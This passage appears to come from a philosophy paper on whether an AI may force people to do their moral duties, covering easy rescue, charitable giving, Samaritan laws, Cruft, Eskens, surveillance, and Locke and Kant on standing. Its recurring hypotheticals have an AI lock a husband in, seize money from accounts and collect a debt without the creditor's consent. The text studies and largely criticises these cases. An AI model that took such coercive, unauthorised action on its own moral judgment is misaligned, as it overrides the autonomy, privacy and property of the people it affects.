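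Arneson (1992) observes in *Property Rights in Persons* that market societies generally do not force individuals to help one another, with two prominent exceptions. Many have conscripted men into the army, and some require people at the scene of an emergency to help the victims. A strict believer in self-ownership has to condemn both.

But Arneson adds that both are plausibly in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will need help, and that neither is meant to redistribute much. The passer-by was once a child who might have fallen into a pond, so he has gained from a rule that requires easy rescues. The woman in *Giving* may never gain anything from a rule that sends her money to strangers. If mutual benefit justifies the exceptions, someone could weaken self-ownership enough to let the AI compel the rescue but not take her money.

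The appeal to self-ownership is stronger when the help must come from a person's body. Miller notes that the duty of rescue has been used to argue that healthy people must supply blood and bone marrow to those who need them. Giving blood may be less of a burden to the passer-by than ruining his suit, yet many people who would let the AI force him into the pond would not let it take his blood by force. A right over one's body that protects strongly against having blood taken, but only weakly against being forced into a pond, fits these judgements better than full self-ownership does.

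### Valentini on membership of a society

In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded Staten Island in New York. Glenda Moore's car got stuck, and the current pulled away her two sons, who were two and four years old. She knocked on several doors, but nobody helped her, and the boys died. New York law did not require the neighbours to help, so nobody could prosecute them. Three months later, Congress set aside $51 billion of public money for the storm's victims. In *Social Samaritan Justice*, Valentini (2015) asks whether the law is right to force taxpayers to help but not neighbours. She argues that it is not, roughly as follows.

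1. Justice entitles each person to a roughly equal sphere of freedom in which to pursue his or her own aims.
2. Members of a society constantly restrict one another's freedom by upholding common rules, such as those of property.
3. So they owe it to one another to arrange these rules so that everyone has a roughly equal sphere.
4. Rules that leave people in need without help, when others could give it at reasonable cost, fail to do this.
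5. So members in need have an enforceable claim to help against the state.
6. The state cannot have emergency workers everywhere, so citizens who happen to be nearby must sometimes act on its behalf.

This is why Valentini thinks it makes no difference whether people help with money or with bodily service. Both are ways of carrying out the same duty of the state, and they differ only in which citizens are well placed to provide them. Every taxpayer can help pay to rebuild a house, but only the people behind those doors could have taken Moore in. She would have the state collect taxes in advance and punish people who refuse easy rescues. Rescuers could claim a tax deduction, so that nobody does more than a fair share.

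Everyone has a duty of beneficence to help people outside their own society, but Valentini holds that those people have no right to the help, and that forcing someone to give it always wrongs the giver to some extent. She says the same of help for reckless people, such as a woman who repeatedly gambles away most of what she has. Even so, she thinks that someone may force a bystander to save a reckless driver's life, because this is the lesser evil, and that the driver must then compensate the bystander.

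Valentini argues that Moore did not have a right to her neighbours' help just because they could easily give it. Being able to help does not tie a particular helper to a particular victim, since the same neighbours could have helped hundreds of other people by giving to charities. She imagines two injured travellers on the same excursion, Tom, who hired a guide called Jack, and Greg, who did not. Jack ought to help both, but Tom has a contract that entitles him to Jack's help. Greg has nothing similar, so Valentini thinks that anyone who says he has a right to Jack's help is merely asserting it.

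Miller disagrees, because he thinks a person who finds a stranger drowning in a foreign country has just as strong a duty to help as at home, and must sacrifice just as much. Suppose a local child falls into the pond on Monday and a tourist's child falls in on Tuesday, and an AI acting for the state forces a passer-by to rescue each of them. If the two countries are fully independent of each other, Valentini's view implies that the AI wrongs the passer-by on Tuesday but not on Monday. She softens this by pointing out that few countries are so independent, and that it may still be right to force the second rescue. But it is still odd that the passer-by's complaint should depend on which country the child comes from.

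Her argument is more persuasive about money. It explains why a state does not wrong rich people when it taxes them to help their fellow citizens. But like Kant's defence of such taxes, it does not support an AI that takes the money on its own initiative, because the needy have their claim against the state, and the AI does not act for the state.

### Melkevik's case against punishing people who do not help

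Melkevik, in *Against Samaritan Laws*, agrees that people should obviously save drowning children, but argues against punishing those who do not. Several of his objections are economic. If someone drowns near a beach with a hundred potential rescuers, investigating and prosecuting them all would cost a lot, and the money would save more lives if spent on a lifeguard. A small fine would change very little. A prison sentence might drive strong swimmers away from crowded beaches, where they could have helped. The rich could escape the duty by hiring good lawyers or buying a private beach. Melkevik mentions the reply that avoiding beaches just to escape an occasional easy rescue makes little sense, and he accepts that only a harsh law would be likely to keep swimmers away.

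Most of these are objections to courts and prisons. If an AI made a bystander turn back in time to help, no trial would be needed, and he could not escape the duty by hiring a lawyer the next day. But strong swimmers might still avoid any beach that the AI was watching.

Melkevik also has objections that do not depend on cost. He argues that compulsion makes it impossible to tell who is acting from altruism, but this is a point about the value of freely given help. He also argues that failing to help someone is not the same as causing the harm. The objection to Smith's argument applies here too, since need may justify force even where nobody has done harm.

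The remaining objection is that a duty to rescue intrudes on the area of life in which each person should be sovereign. Yet Melkevik also thinks that life-saving services such as firefighting and healthcare should be public, because nobody should have to beg to be saved. Presumably taxpayers would fund them, so the state could take a man's money every year to save strangers, but not ten minutes of his time when nobody else could save the drowning child. This is the double standard that Valentini rejects. Melkevik could reply that a tax is predictable and spread over everyone, while a rescue interrupts whoever happens to be there. Valentini's tax deduction would spread the cost, but it would not make the interruption more predictable. That seems a reason to keep enforceable duties to rescue rare and easy, as Miller also wants, rather than to have none.

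### What the law requires

Many legislatures already treat easy rescue as a duty the state may enforce. Kaufman's *Bad Samaritan Laws* collects more than 200 past, present or proposed laws from around the world that require people to help others in danger or notify the authorities. A general duty to rescue is common in continental Europe and Latin America but rare in English-speaking countries. In the United States, Minnesota, Rhode Island, Vermont and Wisconsin require bystanders to give some help. Twenty-nine states have either a law of this kind or a narrower one, such as a duty to report certain crimes.

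| Place | Whom or what the duty covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| France | A person in danger | 5 years in prison and a €75,000 fine |
| Poland | A person in immediate danger of death or serious injury | 3 years in prison |
| Denmark | A person who seems lifeless or in mortal danger | 2 years in prison |
| Norway | A person at obvious risk of death or considerable harm | 6 months in prison |
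| Netherlands | A person in immediate mortal danger, if that person then dies | 3 months in prison |
| Vermont | A person exposed to grave physical harm | $100 fine |
| Massachusetts | Reporting certain violent crimes | $2,500 fine |

The 1983 Massachusetts law, quoted in Kaufman's *Reports of crimes to law enforcement officials*, applies only to people at the scene who know that someone is a victim of murder, manslaughter, rape or armed robbery. Hawaii's law requires a little more. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Duty to Rescue/Report Statutes*, people at the scene of a crime there must try to get police or medical help for a victim they know to be seriously hurt. These laws generally exempt people who would have to put themselves in danger.

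Legal systems can differ sharply on whether they punish people for failing to help. Hunt describes how five teenagers in Florida filmed Jamel Dunn drowning in a pond in 2017 and laughed as he screamed for help. Prosecutors did not charge them with failing to help, because Florida law did not require them to. In Germany a year earlier, several customers stepped over a man who had collapsed in a bank lobby in Essen and who later died. They were identified from security footage and received fines of several thousand euros.

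Melkevik says European countries do not normally enforce these laws, but the Essen case shows they sometimes do. Ashton reports that American states have rarely, if ever, enforced theirs. Kaufman (2018), in *Turning Bystanders into Upstanders Amid Sexual Crimes*, argues that such laws can work, because people fear the penalty and the publicity or because prosecutors can offer a bystander immunity in return for testimony. But he says it is unclear how many people have faced charges. Neither he nor Melkevik measures how many lives the laws save or how many deaths they cause, so their effects remain in dispute.

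The laws are only indirect evidence about *Pond*. They show that many lawmakers think a state may punish people for refusing an easy rescue, but it does not follow that a private party may threaten the passer-by on the spot, as the AI does. Miller would allow the threat but takes no position on whether the law should punish a refusal.

### Giving £5,000 over ten years

Suppose the woman in *Giving* ought to give £5,000 over the next ten years to good causes of her choice. An AI takes £500 from her account each year and sends it to the cause that does the most good. After ten years it will have taken the full £5,000. To see what difference latitude makes, assume for the moment that others may enforce her duty to give the total.

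The woman owed £5,000 to a good cause of her choice by the end of the tenth year. She did not owe £500 in the first year, or anything to the best cause in particular, so she has not neglected any duty when the AI takes the first £500. She may have been planning to give the whole sum in the tenth year, which an AI that is right about her duties would know was permissible.

How long she may wait depends on how much she can afford to give each year. If she can spare at most £1,000 a year, she can give nothing for five years and still do her duty. She then owes £5,000 with five years left, so she must give £1,000 in each. If she can never spare more than £500 a year, she has no choice about timing from the start, and the AI takes each £500 when it falls due. In general, she may wait as long as the most she could give in the remaining years is more than what she still owes.

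Her choice of cause does not run out in this way. Even in the sixth year, the AI could demand £1,000 and ask her where to send it. Suppose she names the hospice that nursed her mother, which does half as much good with the money as the charity the AI would choose. The AI has no ground for overruling her, because she had no duty to do the most good. If she refuses to name a cause, the AI could reasonably choose one itself.

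Even if the AI sends the £5,000 to a better cause than the hospice she would have chosen, it harms her, because she must then either give the hospice nothing or give more than her duty required.

The state also takes fixed sums at fixed times for purposes that individual taxpayers have not chosen. On Valentini's view, though, a tax for the needy collects what citizens owe one another as a matter of justice. If £3,000 of the woman's £5,000 were owed in this way, the law could decide when and where she paid it, and she would have latitude only over the other £2,000.

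### Choosing one bystander out of a hundred

Suppose a hundred people stand around the pond, all able to swim, and the child needs only one of them. No particular person has to go in. If the AI picks a man and threatens him until he goes in, has it taken away a choice that was his, as it did when it chose the woman's charity?

Miller thinks the duty in such cases falls first on the group. Its members must use a fair method, such as drawing straws, to decide who goes in, and the person chosen then has an enforceable duty. If they choose someone out of prejudice, justice does not require him to go. If they fail to agree, each still has a strong moral reason to save the child, but Miller thinks the duty of justice stays with the group.

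Miller does not discuss an outsider who chooses the rescuer, but his view seems to allow an AI to do so. The bystanders have to cooperate in some fair method, and when the child has a minute left, the only one available may be a lottery that the AI draws in a fraction of a second. Each of the hundred bystanders would have a one in a hundred chance of having to go in. The AI might instead choose the strongest swimmer, for whom the rescue is safest, and have everyone share the cost. If the rescue ruins his £200 suit, each of the hundred, including him, would pay £2. The AI should not choose anyone if somebody is already wading in.

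So the AI may pick one, and the man it picks loses less than the woman in *Giving*. She was free to prefer the hospice whatever anyone else did, while he was free to stay on the bank only if someone else went in, which nobody was going to do.

If the man chosen by lot runs away, may the AI force someone else to help? Miller thinks that people who step in for those who fail to do their share are usually performing a humanitarian duty, which others may not enforce. He is unsure about cases where helping would require very little of the helper and do a great deal of good. But if the AI had to leave the other ninety-nine people alone, one man's flight would weaken the child's claim on them, and that is hard to believe. Hunt imagines that you and four friends see a man drowning, and that your friends could easily phone for help but do not. He finds it difficult to see how their failure affects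 your own duty. Hunt seems right about a single easy rescue, so the AI may draw lots again in such a case.

Miller's view is more plausible when there is a lot of extra work. If five people could each save one of five victims and four refuse, the fifth has some complaint against an AI that forces him to do all five rescues, though he has a stronger complaint against the four who refused.

### Which kinds of help others may enforce

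The case for enforcement is strongest in an easy rescue, where an identifiable person is in urgent danger, a passer-by could save her with little sacrifice, and neither the enforcer nor any volunteer will do so. The passer-by would have a legitimate complaint about being forced only if he had an almost unlimited right to withhold his body and labour, and even libertarians seldom act as if people had such a right. A dangerous rescue is different because people generally have no duty to attempt one, except perhaps when their own earlier refusal to help made it dangerous.

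A state may also use taxes to enforce its members' duties to help one another. It does not follow that anyone else may collect the money, even someone who knows how much each person owes.

These arguments are much harder to extend to giving beyond what the law requires. Other donors could also save anyone the woman's donation would save, and an AI that enforced every such opportunity to give would soon take over much of her life. Valentini thinks that forcing beneficence wrongs the giver even when it is justified, and Miller's argument does not extend to beneficence. At most, an enforcer could demand the sum she owes once she can no longer put off giving it, and it would have to let her choose the cause. It could never require her to put her money to its best use, because she did not owe that to anyone.

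None of these arguments supports enforcing smaller kindnesses, such as visiting a lonely uncle or carrying a neighbour's shopping. A nephew may have a duty to visit, but his uncle is in no urgent danger, and the visit is not part of what citizens owe one another under fair rules.

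## Why some duties are unenforceable, and whether the reasons apply to an enforcer that does not err

A nephew who never visits his lonely uncle neglects a real duty, and so does the husband in *Affair*. Many people would object if an AI forced either of them to fulfil it, but none of the arguments so far explains why force would be wrong in both of these cases but not in *Assault*. Without such an explanation, we have little more than a strong impression to support the first premise of the argument for resistance, that some moral duties are unenforceable.

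Barry and McTernan (2022), in *A Puzzle of Enforceability*, look for the missing explanation of why some duties are unenforceable. They call a duty *enforcement-apt* if someone about to neglect it can be liable to forcible interference when force is necessary to make her comply. In one of their examples, some people accept that a spouse in a monogamous marriage ought to be faithful, but deny that anyone can compel her to be so without violating her rights.

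Barry and McTernan test three ways to explain why some duties seem unenforceable. The first looks for a feature that distinguishes these duties from enforceable ones, and they find none that works. The second denies that any duty is strictly unenforceable, and says that duties differ only in how people may enforce them and who may do it. They think this largely fails. The third appeals to the wider bad effects on society of enforcing some duties. They see some promise in this, but only for people who accept a controversial set of moral commitments. Which explanation is right matters for an AI, because the effects on society may depend on who enforces the duty, while a feature of the duty itself would not.

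### Five features that might mark unenforceable duties

The simplest suggestion is that people may enforce only stringent duties, meaning important ones. But a council may fine a driver for overstaying in a parking space, which is a trivial wrong. An affair can break up a family, yet nobody may lock a husband in to prevent one. Importance does limit how much force people may use, since nobody may shoot a man over a parking space, but it doesn't explain why locking the husband in is wrong.

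Latitude does not help the husband either, because he has none about tonight. Having latitude also does not always protect someone from being forced. In *Expressive Duties Are Demandable and Enforceable* (Eskens 2024), someone can save either Dan or Dunya from drowning without sacrificing anything, and may choose which. Eskens thinks that if this person is unwilling to save either, others may force him to save Dan, even though he was free to save Dunya.

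Perhaps people may enforce a duty only if someone has a right to its performance. This fits gratitude, since Cruft thinks that people owe their benefactors thanks but that the benefactors have no right to them. It does not fit the duty not to damage rock formations, which Cruft says is arguably owed to nobody. A park ranger may surely stop a man from carving his initials into a stalactite. The proposal also has trouble explaining why fidelity is unenforceable, because the husband made a promise and promises normally give people rights. Cruft reports that Leif Wenar would deny that a duty gives anyone a right unless the duty is enforceable. But if Wenar is right, we cannot cite the lack of a right to explain why fidelity is unenforceable, because we would have to know that it is unenforceable before we could know that the right is lacking.

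A fourth suggestion is that a duty is unenforceable if its value depends on the motive for fulfilling it. Parents ought to look after their children out of love, but the state may force a father who feels none to feed his child, because she needs the food whatever he feels. Similarly, the wife in *Affair* may want her husband to stay at home because he loves her, but she presumably also wants him not to sleep with someone else, and the lock ensures that he doesn't. Barry and McTernan, in a passage that Cruft quotes, agree that complying with a duty of fidelity has some value even when it is forced.

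The remaining explanation, that unenforceable duties are the intimate ones, also seems to fail. The father's duty to feed his child and a husband's duty not to hit his wife both belong to family life, but other people may enforce them. Some duties about sex are enforceable too. If a man knows he has a dangerous infection and is about to sleep with his wife without telling her, someone may surely hold him back until she finds out. And gratitude to a stranger who returned a lost wallet is not intimate, though few people would allow anyone to force it.

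A more complicated feature might fit every case. We could say that a duty of intimacy is unenforceable unless neglecting it endangers someone's body, property or basic needs. That would protect the husband from enforcement but not the father. But we would still need to explain why a betrayal, which may hurt more than a punch, should count for less. Without that explanation, the rule only describes the duties we already thought unenforceable.

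These counterexamples rely on judgements that readers may not share. Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, studied related judgements in four experiments with 1,438 participants. In one story, an airline seats two newlyweds apart, and another passenger refuses to swap seats to let them sit together. In another, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will probably wake the neighbours. In the first experiment, participants rated such behaviour about 36 on average on a scale from bad (0) to good (100), but about 62 on a scale from impermissible to permissible. In a later experiment, the more strongly participants thought someone had a right to do something, the more permissible they thought it was, but their views about rights did not predict whether they thought it was wrong.

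So people seem to distinguish what someone has a right to do from what is right. But participants also rated the generous choices, such as giving up the seat, as optional, so the stories are not clear cases of neglected duty. Someone could think the passenger may refuse because he has no duty to swap, whereas the husband does have a duty. The experimenters also did not ask whether anyone may make the passenger move.

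### Forcing people to apologise or say thank you

Philosophers often call gratitude and apology unenforceable because both require a particular motive. According to *What Is Wrong with Empirical-Legal Research into Victimhood?*, the prevailing view among scholars of court-ordered apologies is that compelling an apology is highly problematic, because a compelled apology does not authentically express the offender's remorse. Cruft thinks the same is true of love, since a spell that overrode an unfaithful lover's will would produce only an imitation of fidelity.

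Eskens separates three things that "unenforceable" could mean: force cannot bring about what the duty requires, force can bring it about but defeats its purpose, or force is wrong to use. These do not all give the person forced the same complaint. If force achieves nothing, nothing justifies it, and the person forced can object on that ground. But an AI that locks the husband in has kept him from his lover, even if it has not made him faithful. So Cruft's point, like Kant's about ends, does not show that the husband has a claim against being locked in.

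Eskens goes further, arguing that people may sometimes force others to apologise or give thanks. In one case, Amy spreads a nasty rumour about a colleague, Asef, and he loses his job. She is sorry but too ashamed and frightened to face him. Weeks later she sees him at a party and tries to slip away. Her friend Avia blocks her path and pushes her back into the room, and Amy apologises. The apology is still sincere, so it keeps its value despite the push, and Avia does not seem to have wronged Amy.

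Even an insincere expression may sometimes be enough. Eskens suggests that someone who receives a thoughtful gift but cannot make himself feel grateful may do all he needs to by acting convincingly as if he were, because the giver then receives the recognition that was due. Eskens also answers an objection from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, that nothing we do *to* an offender can amount to his apologising. If a nervous wedding guest tries to escape giving a speech he promised, the other guests can enforce his promise by tapping their glasses and announcing him, even though only he can say the words.

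Fred Berger thought that someone who demands thanks for a gift reveals that he gave it partly to win favour, so he is owed less gratitude than it seemed. Eskens points out that this does not apply when a third party makes the demand. An AI would usually be a third party, so its demand would reveal nothing about why the benefactor helped.

Eskens has a good case against the view that nobody may ever enforce a duty of this kind, but the examples support less force than they appear to. Amy already wants to apologise and might thank Avia the next day, whereas the husband wants to go out. In another example, Chloe keeps putting off thanking the woman who saved her life, until her spouse threatens to cancel their holiday. The spouse presumably already has a say in whether they go. Similarly, the wife in *Affair* could tell her husband that she will leave him if he goes out tonight, and few people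 would say that she had wronged him, because she has a right to leave. An AI that suspended Chloe's passport until she wrote a thank-you letter would need some further right to use that power over her.

In Eskens's most serious case, Farah once saved a man called Fritz from a fire, and now she is trapped in another fire and only he can save her. The risk is slightly greater than a rescuer would normally have to take, but Eskens thinks Fritz owes her the rescue out of gratitude. A bystander falsely promises him a large reward, and he goes in. The bystander deceives Fritz but does not coerce him. Much of what justifies the trick is that Farah would otherwise die, so it would be much harder to defend if she only wanted a card.

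Barry and McTernan think that approaches mostly fail if they treat every duty as enforceable and say that some duties just permit very little force. The examples above might seem to support such an approach, but another of Eskens's examples suggests a difficulty for it. You have promised to meet a friend at the pub but would rather stay in. Eskens thinks that your spouse may lift you off the couch and push you towards the door. If the amount of permissible force increased with the harm of breaking the promise, your spouse could use much more force to keep you from having an affair. Yet many people who would laugh off being pushed out to the pub would object if their spouse locked the door to prevent an affair.

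### Cruft on force without side effects

Cruft has a different way of denying that any duty is completely unenforceable. He accepts that nobody may force gratitude or fidelity in the everyday sense. But he thinks that every duty is enforceable in a technical sense, which he uses to define what a duty is:

- A person has a *duty* to do something if and only if she has a reason to do it whose nature makes her unwillingness, in itself, no reason for some other person or people not to make her do it.

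Cruft's householder has no duty to repaint her grey wall, so her decision to leave it grey gives everyone a reason not to interfere, even if the decision is a poor one. If she had promised a neighbour that she would paint it, her unwillingness would no longer give him that reason.

To isolate this effect, Cruft borrows an idea from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. Suppose we could "simply make" people do things, by a spell whose only bad effect was to override their will. Cruft thinks at least some enforcer could permissibly use it whenever people had a duty to do what they were made to do. In practice, force almost always has other bad effects, and these explain the apparent exceptions. Forcing a citizen not to vote for a fascist party denies her equal political standing, even if it is done by magic. Forcing a rich man to give to charity undermines the social value of respect for legal property.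 And fidelity, as we have seen, cannot be forced, because forced behaviour does not count as fidelity.

This revises Mill's view that people have no ground for complaint when others force them to do their duty. Cruft says that they have none *if the only burden on them is that someone has overridden their will*. The husband in *Affair* therefore cannot complain merely that he wanted to go out. He has to point to some other burden, or argue that the AI is not among those who may disregard his wishes. Cruft leaves open who may disregard them.

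The spell is the closest thing in this debate to a flawless enforcer, but it is not obviously gentle. Suppose that the AI, instead of locking the door, could make the husband's legs carry him back to the sofa, without confining him or alerting the neighbours. Surely he would have more to complain about than if he had found the door locked. Cruft could reply that control over one's own body and mind is a separate value from respect for one's choices. But then it is hard to think of any way to override a person's will without interfering with that control, and the claim that force would be permissible without side effects would have little bearing on any force an AI could actually use.

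### Which reasons depend on the enforcer

Some reasons philosophers have given against enforcing duties concern the defects of courts, police and neighbours. Others concern the person forced, or that person's relationships. The table sorts the reasons by how far they still apply when the enforcer is accurate and needs few resources.

| Reason not to use force | Depends mainly on | With an accurate, cheap enforcer |
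|---|---|---|
| It might be wrong about the duty or the facts | The enforcer | Disappears |
| It might abuse its power | The enforcer | Disappears only while nobody else can take control of it |
| Enforcement costs too much | The enforcer | Disappears, but people face force more often |
| Enforcement injures people | Both | Shrinks, unless people fight back |
| Enforcement requires watching private life | Both | Remains, and may get worse |
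| Forced gratitude or fidelity is not the real thing | The person forced | Remains |
| Correcting a vote denies the voter equal standing | The person forced | Remains |
| Some choices are a person's own to make | The person forced | Remains, if it was a good reason to begin with |

Pufendorf's worry that courts could hardly weigh all the circumstances of a favour disappears if the AI knows exactly what the beneficiary owes. Mill's fear of giving magistrates unlimited power is harder to dismiss. Even an AI that judges duties accurately and only makes people do them needs control over doors, bank accounts and much else, and someone might steal that control or alter the AI.

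Making enforcement cheap has a drawback, because expense is one of the main things that now keep enforcement rare. A police force that has to pay its officers cannot send one to every quarrel, so it ignores most small wrongs. If force cost nothing, an AI could step in each time someone was about to break a trivial promise, snub a relative or grumble. Each interference might be slight, but a person who met many of them every day would lose a great deal of freedom.

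Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that force stays mild. The lock in *Affair* is mild as long as the husband gives up. If he climbs out of a window, the AI must either let him go or use harsher force on him, no matter how certain it is that he ought to stay at home.

### The surveillance that accuracy requires

A council can enforce parking rules accurately with only a camera at the kerb, and in *Assault* anyone can see the fist. But to know that the husband is about to wrong his wife, the AI has to know whom he is meeting and why, and what the couple promised each other, since some couples allow affairs. Eskens says that permissible force also requires good evidence that the person will probably neglect the duty. To rule out the possibility that the husband will lose his nerve and turn back, the AI would need to know a good deal about his state of mind.

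An AI enforcer would also have to watch many people who are doing nothing wrong. Suppose that married people in a city go out in the evening a million times a year, and that on 1,000 of these evenings they are meeting a lover in breach of their vows. An AI that caught every such case but wrongly suspected 1% of the rest would keep people at home on 9,990 innocent evenings, about ten for every guilty one. To reduce this to one innocent evening for every ten guilty ones, it could wrongly suspect only about one in 10,000. Outward signs such as how people dress would hardly be enough for that accuracy, so the AI would have to read messages and listen to conversations, including those of innocent people.

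The choir singers can complain about being watched even if nobody ever locks them in. They have neglected no duty, so the AI can't answer them with either Mill's argument or Hirsch's. The husband had the same complaint before he arranged to meet anyone, but it is separate from any complaint about being locked in.

An AI that acts on what it learns about people cannot keep all of it secret, so a defender cannot call its surveillance harmless just because it does not gossip about, mock or blackmail anyone. When the front door will not open, the wife can guess why. If she knows how the system works, she also learns something each time the door does open. People who know that an AI may act on their private messages will also write them differently, even if no human being reads them.

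Privacy may partly explain why people treat fidelity and gratitude differently from parking and assault, since enforcing the first two accurately means looking into private life. But it cannot fully explain the difference, because parents also neglect children in private, and many people accept that a social worker may enter the home to check. The importance of privacy depends on what is at stake, so someone who thought an affair as serious as child neglect would need another reason not to enforce fidelity.

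### If social costs are the whole explanation

Harm to society gives the husband a complaint of his own only if people's claims on one another depend on which general rules have the best effects. The explanation therefore needs at least one controversial assumption. Mill could accept it, but Kant could not, and neither could anyone who thinks that people have their basic rights whatever the effects.

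Suppose we remove the social costs of enforcement as far as we can. The husband tells his household AI where he is going when he asks it to book a taxi, so it has not spied on him. It makes no mistake, tells nobody, and locks the door for one evening. If social costs were the whole explanation for why his duty is unenforceable, he would have little left to complain about. Some costs might remain, because people who heard about such cases would stop confiding in their assistants. But his protection would last only as long as those costs outweighed the harm to his wife, and his claim would weaken as the AI became better at avoiding them.

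A rule that let neighbours lock each other in on suspicion would still do a lot of harm, so they would not be allowed to do it. Locking the husband in would therefore wrong him if a neighbour did it but not if the AI did. He would have lost his claim because someone built a better enforcer, though nothing had changed about him, his marriage or his promise.

Claims do sometimes depend on how much others can find out, even if that sounds odd. If a ship arrives with a disease on board and the port has no reliable test, the doctors may have to keep everyone on the ship. Once they have one, a healthy passenger has a claim to go ashore that he lacked before, and an infected passenger can no longer object that the doctors are guessing. So a defender of the social-costs explanation can say that the husband's claim against force always depended on what others could find out.

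The comparison is less convincing if people still object to the lock when they believe the drawbacks have gone. Many probably would, saying that the husband's marriage is none of the AI's business. But they may be objecting to the AI rather than to the force. If his wife had heard him book the taxi and locked the door herself, some of them would think she had gone too far, but others would take her side.

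## Whether moral superiority entitles an agent to enforce

The husband in *Affair* made his promise to his wife, so whether he keeps it is her business. An AI that locks the door has to explain why it is the AI's business too. Knowing better than anyone what he ought to do is not enough, because someone can know exactly what a man owes without having the standing to make him do it. Smith gave the power to compel good conduct to people with jurisdiction rather than to the wise.

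### Locke and Gold on private enforcement

The English philosopher John Locke believed in a law of nature, a moral law that binds people even where there is no government. He held that without a government, anyone may punish a person who breaks this law, even if the victim was somebody else. He argued that the law would be pointless if nobody could enforce it, and that among equals, whatever one person may do to enforce it, the rest may do too. As Gold points out, Locke thought only the victim has a right to compensation. If a thief kills a farmer's cow, any passer-by may punish the thief, but only the farmer has a right to make him pay for the cow.

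On Locke's view, an AI that counted as a person would have the right to restrain the man in *Assault* because everyone has that right, not because the AI is wise. Everyone would also have the right to punish the AI if it broke the law of nature, so Locke's argument does not support an AI's claim to a special position.

Locke thought that people hand over their right to punish when they form a state. Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* traces this view to the worry that even honest people favour their own side when they enforce justice for themselves. An impartial AI would not have that fault. It might also argue that it kept its right to punish because it never joined the agreement to form a state. But a foreigner who moves to a new country never joined the agreement either, and she may not set up her own police force there.

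Gold's theory is narrower than Locke's. He imagines two people living without a government, one of whom promises the other a table if she helps build his house. She works for hours, and he keeps the table. Gold thinks she may take it, presumably without violence, and that he has a duty not to stop her. If he had only promised to have lunch with her and then changed his mind five minutes later, she could reproach him but not force him to go. Gold thinks her labour makes the difference, because it lets her regard what he promised as hers. He admits it would take at least another paper to explain in general why some rights permit force and others only a rebuke.

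The wife in *Affair* has kept her own vow for years, but few people would say that this makes her husband's fidelity her property. Gold could reply that the spouses did not sell each other their vows. In that case she may be entitled only to rebuke him, and she has no right to use force that she could transfer to an AI.

Gold thinks that even when force may be used to enforce a duty, strangers usually lack the standing to use it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. If a bystander orders you to hand over something you promised to someone else, you can tell him that it is none of his business, but you cannot say that to the person you promised it to. Similarly, anyone may tell a careless driver to pay for the injury he caused, but perhaps only the victim, or someone acting for her, may make him pay. Gold makes an exception for emergencies, such as when a bystander tackles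 a thief running off with a stranger's bag.

*Assault* and *Pond* are emergencies. The neighbour and the child have no time to appoint anyone to act for them, and nobody could doubt that they want help. For other cases, Gold describes common views about standing without trying to prove them right, so we still need a reason why a stranger who knows exactly what one person owes another should not intervene.

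### A debt that the creditor might forgive

Nadia has lent her brother Tom £200, which he must repay by Friday. On Friday evening he has the money but is about to spend it on a concert ticket, so an AI moves £200 from his account to hers. The AI is right about the amount and the date, and Tom has no excuse. But Nadia was planning to tell him on Sunday that he could keep the money, because he has been driving their mother to hospital every week.

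A creditor may insist on payment, wait, or forgive the debt, and Gold accepts that the woman in his example might forgive the man who kept the table. The AI made this choice for Nadia when it collected the £200. She can send the money back, but that isn't quite the same as forgiving the debt, and Tom may always suspect that she sent the AI.

It is less obvious that the AI has wronged Tom. He did owe the money on Friday, and nobody had released him from the debt. But when he borrowed it, he made himself answerable only to his sister, who might let him off. Since she would have done so, the AI has cost him £200. If she had been going to insist on payment, his only complaint would be that the wrong party collected it, which is much less serious, though he might still mind.

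The AI could have asked Nadia. If she had told it to collect Tom's debt, it would have been acting for her, and Tom could no longer have said that the debt was none of its business. Even if the AI knew her well enough to predict her answer, it should still have asked, just as a bank that could predict perfectly which payments its customers would approve would still have to wait for their approval. A prediction may be good enough when there is no time to ask, as with the thief, but Tom's debt could have waited until Sunday.

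In *Affair*, to ask the wife's permission, the AI would have to tell her that her husband is on his way to meet someone else, which would hurt her, perhaps as much as the affair. If it does not ask, it acts on her claim without her permission, and she might have preferred to see whether he would turn back by himself. In *Giving*, there may be nobody with a claim for the AI to ask.

However, standing to enforce a duty cannot always come from a person with a claim. A park ranger who protects a stalactite from vandals gets that authority from the public. Kant thought that people could not rightfully enforce even their own claims without public authority.

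### Kant on enforcing one's own judgement

Locke worried about biased enforcers, but Kant's argument, as Ripstein reconstructs it, also applies to unbiased ones, because moral principles leave some questions open. The principle that people lose property they abandon doesn't settle how long a thing must lie unused before it counts as abandoned. Nor does the principle that accepting an offer makes a contract settle whether an acceptance by post counts when it is sent or when it arrives. Two honest people can therefore apply the same principles and reach different answers. If one of them enforces her answer, from the other's point of view she is simply imposing her will.

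Suppose a neighbour repairs and starts riding a bicycle that has stood in a shared hallway for eight months, and then the owner wants it back. A rule that treats bicycles as abandoned after six months would be reasonable, and so would one that waits two years. An AI that knew everything about morality might still be unable to say whose bicycle it is, because nobody has set the period. If it settled on a year and returned the bicycle to the owner, it would be making a rule rather than applying an existing one.

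Kant denied that anyone is born with the authority to make such rules for others. In a passage that Ava Thomas Wright quotes in *Rightful Machines* (2022), he says that each person has a right to do what seems right and good to them without depending on another's opinion. He argues that deciding for another person always risks wronging them, whereas nobody wrongs himself by deciding for himself, so only the united will of everyone can make law. In practice this means a state, in which a legislature makes the rules, courts apply them and officials enforce them.

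One objection is that no state has ever had everyone's agreement. Ripstein answers that people cannot object when others make them accept common institutions, because they would in effect be demanding to use force on their own say-so. This answer requires so little of a state that, in a place without a government, an AI that set up courts and published its rules in advance might also satisfy it. But where people already have a legislature and courts, an AI that enforces its own rules is itself using force on its own say-so.

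Tom's debt differs from the bicycle case because he and Nadia agreed on the sum and the date. Ripstein accepts that some cases are easy, such as returning something borrowed. For these cases Kant needs a second argument, about assurance. Rights have to limit everyone in the same way, and they do not if only strong people can enforce theirs. An AI that collected everybody's debts would make people more equal in this respect, but nobody could collect from the AI. If it broke Tom's phone while stopping him from buying the ticket, he would get compensation only if it chose to pay.

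In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) raises a related worry about AIs with minds like ours. Arvan thinks that such AIs and humans would each need an appropriate amount of control over the other, and that the vast difference in their abilities would make justice between them very hard to achieve.

Gold and Kant therefore disagree about the table. Gold thinks the man must let the woman take it, but acknowledges that Ripstein's work suggests the man could rightly resist while there is no state. They disagree less about people living under a government. Gold sees the right to sue as the state's substitute for the self-help it usually forbids, so he too would normally send a creditor to court.

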